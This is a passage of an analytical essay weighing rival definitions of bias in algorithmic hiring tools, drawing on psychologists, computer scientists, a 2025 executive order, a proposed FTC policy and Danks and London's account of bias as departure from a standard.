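Campion, who studies employment testing at Purdue University, argues in *Algorithmic Bias in Hiring* (2025) that differences in hiring may come from "true differences in skills, not bias". The argument has three premises:

1. A tool is biased only if its scores are systematically wrong.
2. Some groups of applicants may have more of the skills a job requires than other groups.
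3. A tool that measured those skills correctly would then select the groups at different rates.

Unequal selection rates therefore do not by themselves show bias, which is also the position of the main US professional standards. Campion illustrates the second premise with the claim that men in the past typically had more math skills and women more verbal skills. This is an example of how a real difference could arise, but it is not evidence about the applicants for any particular job.

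In *Human Resources, Artificial Intelligence, & Bias*, a set of slides for an IBM conference, Guenole (2019) explains why psychologists and engineers often misunderstand each other. For industrial psychologists, "fairness is a social judgment, bias is a technical issue", whereas machine learning researchers often use the two words interchangeably. Guenole adds, without giving survey data, that most people struggle to define bias in a testable way and, if pressed, mention different selection rates.

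Guenole quotes a 2017 statement in which a vendor says it compares scores between women and men and between ethnic groups. If the scores are not similar, the vendor says, "we adjust the inputs until they are". In Guenole's view, this treats every observed difference as unreal. If a difference is real, the adjustment removes information about who can do the job.

The argument is sound, but it only concerns unequal selection rates. In a paired-résumé test, the two applications show the same qualifications, so a difference in skills cannot explain why one does better. To define measurement bias, Guenole asks whether an equally capable man and woman can expect the same score. GPT-3.5-turbo fails the racial version of that test because it favors White names over Black names on equivalent applications. A psychologist could therefore call it biased without giving up the technical definition.

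Another reply is that the evidence of a "true difference" may be wrong. Employers usually rely on managers' ratings to identify strong workers, and the managers may have underrated one group. Guenole accepts the general point and contrasts hiring with self-driving cars. People who label road images can easily agree on where the pedestrians are, so engineers could usually ignore labeling errors, but such errors are normal in human resources.

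A gap could therefore have a legitimate cause, as the objection holds, but the employer still has to find out whether it does. Campion likewise advises employers to monitor hiring outcomes and make sure that any differences have job-related reasons.

Campion's account of the evidence is more one-sided than that advice. Campion reports that about 20 sound studies found that algorithms reproduce the group differences in their training data but do not increase them. But the most accurate model in the oversampling experiment described earlier widened the gap between Black and White applicants. Campion also states that algorithms never score gender or race directly, but the St George's program used applicants' sex, and a language model can read a name or anything else left on a résumé.

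In July 2025, Campion found "very little evidence" that algorithmic bias is a widespread problem, partly because the most-cited articles on it were mostly speculation by people with little knowledge of the technology. Bommasani and colleagues later published their analysis of the pymetrics records, which show unequal selection rates at many positions. However, Campion would want to know whether the scores were wrong before calling them biased.

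Not all psychologists use the narrow definition. In *An AI Ethical Issue When Selecting People*, Spector defines bias as irrelevant information entering a decision, whether or not it affects a demographic group. Spector heard an example from a mentor, Herb Meyer, who had asked a group of hiring managers whether height mattered for engineers. They laughed, and Meyer told them they were hiring only tall ones. In their review, Hickman and colleagues called the computer scientists' formal criteria "fairness operationalizations" rather than "algorithmic bias" because many of their fellow psychologists would expect the latter to mean error in measurement or prediction.

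### Whether the word hides tools that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debates about ethical AI often skip the question of whether a product works. They call this the functionality assumption, and think critics of AI make it as often as vendors do. For example, a critic who warns that a program can detect applicants' personalities has accepted the vendor's most doubtful claim.

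Applied to hiring, their argument is that people who worry about bias ask for a bias audit, which usually compares groups' selection rates. A tool whose scores predict nothing can pass such an audit, as the lottery did, and an employer may take the result as a sign of quality. Raji and colleagues report that audits of hiring tools focus mainly on the four-fifths rule and rarely mention validation, which means checking that scores are related to the job.

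Raji and colleagues find the same assumption in research on fairness. Many researchers look for a compromise between accuracy and fairness, which presumes that the original model was accurate enough to be worth keeping. One well-known method removes disparate impact but preserves the order in which a model ranked people. If that order was meaningless, the repaired scores are too. They also criticize *Big Data's Disparate Impact* for accepting that decisions based on data mining will often be at least statistically valid. Selbst co-wrote both papers, so he is partly correcting his own earlier work.

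Amazon's résumé tool supports their complaint, since it became famous for discriminating against women and not for its almost random recommendations.

Raji and colleagues' evidence that AI products often fail is weaker. From a database of more than 800 reported incidents, they selected 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused harm. This is a good way to learn how products fail, but it can't show what share of them do. Language models have also become far better at reading and comparing documents since 2021. The argument about audits still holds, because a model can interpret every line of a résumé correctly and still give scores that don't predict who will work well.

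One reply is that people often discover that a tool uses irrelevant features by comparing groups. Amazon's engineers had a reason to examine the weight of the word "women's" because the ratings were not gender-neutral. Comparing the men and women whom Meyer's managers hired might likewise have exposed the managers' preference for height, since men are taller on average. But this method only works when the irrelevant feature is more common in one group. If a tool favors applicants who upload a PDF, and every group uploads PDFs equally often, comparing selection rates by group will not reveal that preference.

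Defenders of the word can also point out that US law already requires an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is job-related, so complaints about unequal results can force the employer to produce evidence of validity. However, the employer has to do this only after an applicant has shown an adverse impact. The legal test therefore provides no protection against a useless tool with equal selection rates, which is the case that most concerns Raji and colleagues.

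Asking whether a tool works, instead of whether it is biased, would not end the arguments over definitions either. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that functionality is hard to define. A product could meet its vendor's claims because the vendor promised very little. A recruiter might also say that a tool works because it cuts 1,000 applications to 50 in a morning, which it could do without identifying better workers.

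### Biased compared with whom?

Vendors often object that critics hold software to a standard that people do not meet. Sydell, a psychologist and executive at the vendor Modern Hire, wrote in VentureBeat that "we humans are effectively bias machines" and that traditional interviews have a long history of bias. The argument is that if an employer abandons a tool because it is biased, recruiters will choose among the applicants instead, and they may be worse. A claim that a tool is biased is therefore incomplete without a comparison to the recruiters who would replace it.

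Suppose the recruiters whom the invented tool replaced had advanced 50% of group A and 33% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.66. The tool's ratio of 0.76 fails the four-fifths rule, but it is an improvement, and going back to the recruiters would give group B about 20 fewer recommendations.

The US government makes a similar argument about efficiency and quality. Kupor (2026), the director of the Office of Personnel Management, warned in the memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that federal agencies may be compromising both by failing to adopt AI. On this view, the drawbacks of not using a tool should also be considered.

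The demand for a comparison is reasonable, but vendors rarely supply a good one. Sydell states that Modern Hire's automated interview scores were "almost four times lower in bias" than those of trained experts, without defining the measure or giving the data. If "bias" here means a gap between groups, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations in the experts' scores would shrink to about 0.10 in the software's. But the claim would then conflict with Campion's argument. A smaller gap could mean that the software removed the experts' prejudice, or that it failed to detect a real difference in how well people answered. Vendors are inconsistent if they count gaps as bias when their own product reduces them but not when critics find them.

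Human judgment is also less separate from the software than the argument implies. Sydell's program replicated the ratings of expert interviewers, and Hickman and colleagues warn that human ratings used in training can contain two kinds of bias, both of which a model can learn. One kind affects particular groups, as when assessors mark people down for an accent. The other affects everyone and includes the halo effect, in which one good impression raises an assessor's ratings of unrelated qualities.

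The result also depends on which recruiters the model is compared with, and for which applicants. Estimates of racial discrimination vary widely across the employer experiments described earlier, and many newer language models lean in the opposite direction from those employers. A model that treats Black applicants better than a typical recruiter does might still treat disabled applicants worse than a careful recruiter would.

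A tool that is better than a recruiter may still be unacceptable. If an applicant shows that the tool has a disparate impact, the employer must justify using it, and the applicant does not also have to show that recruiters would have been fairer. A single model can also score the same person for many employers, whereas recruiters at different firms have different preferences, so someone rejected by one may appeal to another.

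### Whether correcting bias makes output false

In politics, the dispute is about accuracy. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains that state laws increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". It cites Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The order thus uses "bias" for the kind of correction that the ban's supporters would describe as preventing bias. An order issued a few months earlier had already made this argument, barring federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's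 analysis, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

The December order directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs", and to make states whose laws it considers onerous ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require such alterations. The order does not define a truthful output or give an example of a hiring tool that Colorado's law had made less accurate. Its phrase "may even" leaves open whether this had happened anywhere.

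The order rests on an argument that a model's original output is truthful, and that a law against group differences pushes developers to change it, which makes it false. The first premise is the weak point in hiring, because a score predicts whatever label the developer chose, and that label may be wrong.

Altering a model's scores does not necessarily make them false. In the invented example, managers' ratings imply that 50% of group A and 30% of group B are strong workers. Suppose the model's average scores are 0.50 and 0.30, and the developer adds 0.20 to every score in group B to close the gap. If the ratings are right, group B's new average of 0.50 is false. But if the managers misjudged 80 strong workers in group B, half of that group is strong, so the original average of 0.30 was false and the change corrected it. Adding the same amount to every score in the group would still be crude,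 because it doesn't identify the misjudged workers, and the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by group would probably rule it out.

The order also combines two claims by objecting to both "differential treatment" and "impact". A rule that identical résumés must receive the same score requires a model to ignore the applicant's group. This reduces accuracy only if the group itself helps predict performance, and US law would not let an employer act on that prediction anyway. Requiring equal selection rates across groups is more likely to distort a good prediction. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, requiring a smaller gap between groups lowered the scores' correlation with performance and usually created predictive bias.

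Language models provide the best evidence that correcting for bias can go too far. Post-training increased their preference for women and Black candidates over otherwise identical men and White candidates, and developers' efforts to counter stereotypes are one possible cause. Colorado's law did not cause that preference, and a ban on differential treatment would, on its face, count against it.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC published a proposed policy statement, which it described as a response to AI companies that may be manipulating their systems "contrary to reasonable consumer expectations for objectivity and accuracy" (FTC, 2026). According to Arnold & Porter, the legal theory is that AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their products try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers a product toward another goal may be deceiving them. Under this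 theory, complying with a state law is no excuse. The FTC distinguishes such steering from hallucinations, which are false statements caused by the technology's limits.

A version of this argument could apply to hiring. If a vendor marketed a tool for its validity and then quietly gave up some of that validity to equalize selection rates, the employer would have a fair complaint. The remedy would be to tell the employer. Pymetrics advertised that it debiased its models, so its customers could hardly claim it had hidden this. The proposal would require disclosures prominent enough to change what people expect, including the people a company uses the system on, so applicants might need to be told as well.

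In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), Moriarty, a lawyer who advised a previous FTC chair, disputes the claim that federal law overrides Colorado's, arguing that a company could obey both laws by disclosing what it did. Colorado's original act required measures against algorithmic discrimination but did not expressly require ideological bias. Its 2026 replacement uses existing civil rights laws as the standard, and companies must comply with it from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The FTC still objects to the revised law because it might hold AI companies liable for discrimination that results from how their customers use a product.

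Others dispute the FTC's authority to judge accuracy. EFF (2026), a digital rights organization, argued in joint comments with two other groups that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, said the agency had not shown how complying with state law deceives anyone. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that the proposal does not clearly define "accuracy" or "objectivity". For a hiring tool, the FTC would have to decide whether an accurate score is one that matches past hiring decisions, managers' ratings or the work people actually do.

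### Too vague, or too mild

Critics of AI have their own objections to the word. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that researchers used "racial bias" for at least three different things: names common among Black Americans lying closer to unpleasant words in an embedding, programs detecting different levels of emotion in sentences that differ only in the name, and programs rating tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The first two are about how a system represents people, while the third can affect what happens to the person who wrote the tweet.

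Blodgett and colleagues separate *allocational harms*, in which a system distributes jobs or other opportunities unfairly, from *representational harms*, in which it demeans, stereotypes or ignores a group. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harms as a reason for their research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Many researchers measured stereotypes in word vectors and pointed to résumé filtering as a possible consequence, without testing any résumés. The word-embedding studies by Bolukbasi and colleagues and by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, described earlier, did the same.

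Of the papers, 32% expressed no apparent moral concern and often treated bias as a performance problem. Others mentioned discrimination or injustice without explaining what they meant. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which system behaviors are harmful, how, to whom and why. They also want stereotypes treated as harmful in themselves, even when no one loses a job because of them.

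This criticism applies less to recent hiring research. Gao and colleagues measured interview decisions and Bommasani and colleagues measured selection rates, both of which are direct measures of allocation. The criticism still applies to people who cite an old result about word vectors as evidence that a current screening tool rejects women.

Because the word is so broad, it can also make serious conduct sound technical. "Bias" can describe a developer's harmless penalty on large weights, a model's preference for its own writing, or the rejection of Black applicants because they are Black. Someone who considers such a rejection an injustice may find the word too mild. Blodgett and colleagues support part of this complaint. They want researchers to examine power relations between the people who build a system and the people it affects, which a measure of average error leaves out.

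"Discrimination" is a stronger term than "bias" but harder to prove in the legal sense, since a researcher who tests a model with fictitious résumés can establish neither intent nor an unjustified disparate impact. "Unequal treatment of identical résumés" is more informative than "bias" and claims less than "unlawful discrimination". However, a rejected applicant who sees only an automatic email cannot be expected to know which description fits, so "bias" is useful for raising a suspicion even if it is too broad for reporting a test result.

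Blodgett and colleagues consider analyzing bias "an inherently normative process", one that requires judgments about what is good or harmful, while Guenole considers it technical and leaves such judgments to debates about fairness. Guenole's own slides suggest that the technical analysis is hard to separate from these judgments. They list broadening the definition of job performance as an established way for psychologists to reduce adverse impact. An employer might count helpfulness to colleagues as well as output, for example. Whether a test over-predicts a group's performance can depend on that choice, and an employer cannot use statistics alone to decide what kind of work to value.

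### Bias as departure from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, legal, moral or of some other kind. This definition can accommodate most of these disagreements, because the same tool can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another, so both sides can be right. They also use the word neutrally, so calling something biased does not by itself mean that it is bad.

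Danks and London illustrate the difference between statistical and moral bias with two professions. Women made up 7.8% of US aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are statistically biased because they deviate from women's share of the population. Deciding whether either is morally biased takes a moral standard and more facts, such as whether employers have turned women away. Danks and London think a shortage of women is more likely than a shortage of men to be a sign of discrimination, because these professions have a history of discrimination against women.

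On this account, merely saying that an algorithm is biased is "uninformative". A useful claim specifies the standard, the size and source of the deviation, and a reason to object to it. For example, "Pymetrics' models were biased against Black applicants" could become "at 82 of the 772 positions tested, the selection rate for Black applicants was significantly lower than the highest group's and less than four-fifths of it." Campion and the computer scientists could accept the second sentence and still disagree about what it implies. But they would know that the missing information is whether the scores were wrong.

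Danks and London trace bias to five sources, all of which can occur in hiring. The training data may be unrepresentative. The algorithm may use information it should not, or ignore information that would help. Its calculations may introduce error, which developers sometimes allow deliberately, as when they accept a little statistical bias to make predictions more stable. An employer may use a model on a kind of applicant it was not built for. Finally, a recruiter may misread the output, for example by treating similarity to current employees as a measure of ability, and retraining the model might not help with that.

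Sometimes no design can satisfy every standard. Danks and London imagine that gender is correlated with a trait that matters for job performance but is hard to measure. Using gender as a stand-in for the trait violates a moral and legal norm, but ignoring it makes the model's predictions less accurate. Danks and London do not say which is better in this example, and they doubt that "unbiased" has a clear meaning when such a choice is unavoidable.

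The example also shows a limit of the earlier reply about paired résumés. Two people with identical résumés may still differ in ways that their group helps to predict, so a model that scores them differently could, in principle, be more accurate. In that case, the objection to the model is that employers should judge people as individuals, not that its scores are wrong.

Taken literally, the definition counts every deviation as bias, including random ones. It would cover GPT-oss-120b's differing answers to paired candidates, even though the differences nearly canceled out between Black and White names. Most statisticians would call that inconsistency and reserve "bias" for errors that consistently favor one direction. The definition would be closer to ordinary use if it required the deviation to be systematic.

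A more serious problem is that almost any tool is biased by some standard, and Danks and London do not say which standards deserve attention. A vendor could choose an easy one, meet it and advertise the tool as unbiased. They accept that choosing between standards requires value judgments that technology cannot make. Their proposal makes the choice visible, but this helps only if people then debate it.

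### Three difficult cases

The account can be tested on tools that the rival definitions judge differently:

| Tool | Equal selection rates | Same result for identical résumés | Scores predict performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid test with unequal pass rates | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Model that favors a historically disadvantaged group | Depends on the applicants | Fails | Depends on the model |
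| Useless tool with equal pass rates | Meets | Meets | Fails |

If the valid test in the invented example were perfect, its impact ratio would be 0.60. It would be biased by the standard of equal selection rates, but not as a measure of who can do the job. If group B has fewer strong applicants because its members went to worse schools, someone might object to that history and still accept the test, or might object to an employer that makes the consequences of that history permanent. Calling the test "biased" does not distinguish these positions.

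The instruction-tuned models that selected Black candidates 8% more often than identical White candidates are an example of the second case. By a standard of equal treatment, they were biased against White candidates. Someone who wants hiring to make up for discrimination elsewhere might defend the preference. Danks and London accept that one bias can sometimes offset another. One large experiment on employers implies that recruiters' ratio of Black to White selection rates is 0.91. If a model with a ratio of 1.08 screened applicants first, the combined ratio would be about 0.98, which is closer to equality than the recruiters' ratio alone.

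That calculation assumes that both ratios apply to the same applicants, which an employer would rarely know. Recruiters who treated everyone equally would leave the model's preference in place. Even a perfect offset would equalize only the groups' average chances. A White applicant whom the model rejected would gain nothing from the recruiters' preference at the next step, and Title VII protects that applicant too.

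The third case is a tool that recommends everyone who uploads a PDF and rejects everyone else. Changing the name on an application never changes the result, and if 45% of each group uploads a PDF, the impact ratio is 1.00. An auditor who checked only those two standards could truthfully report finding no bias. The tool is thoroughly biased by Spector's definition, because irrelevant information determines every decision. It is also biased under Danks and London's account if the stated standard is relevance to the job, though most people would just call it useless.
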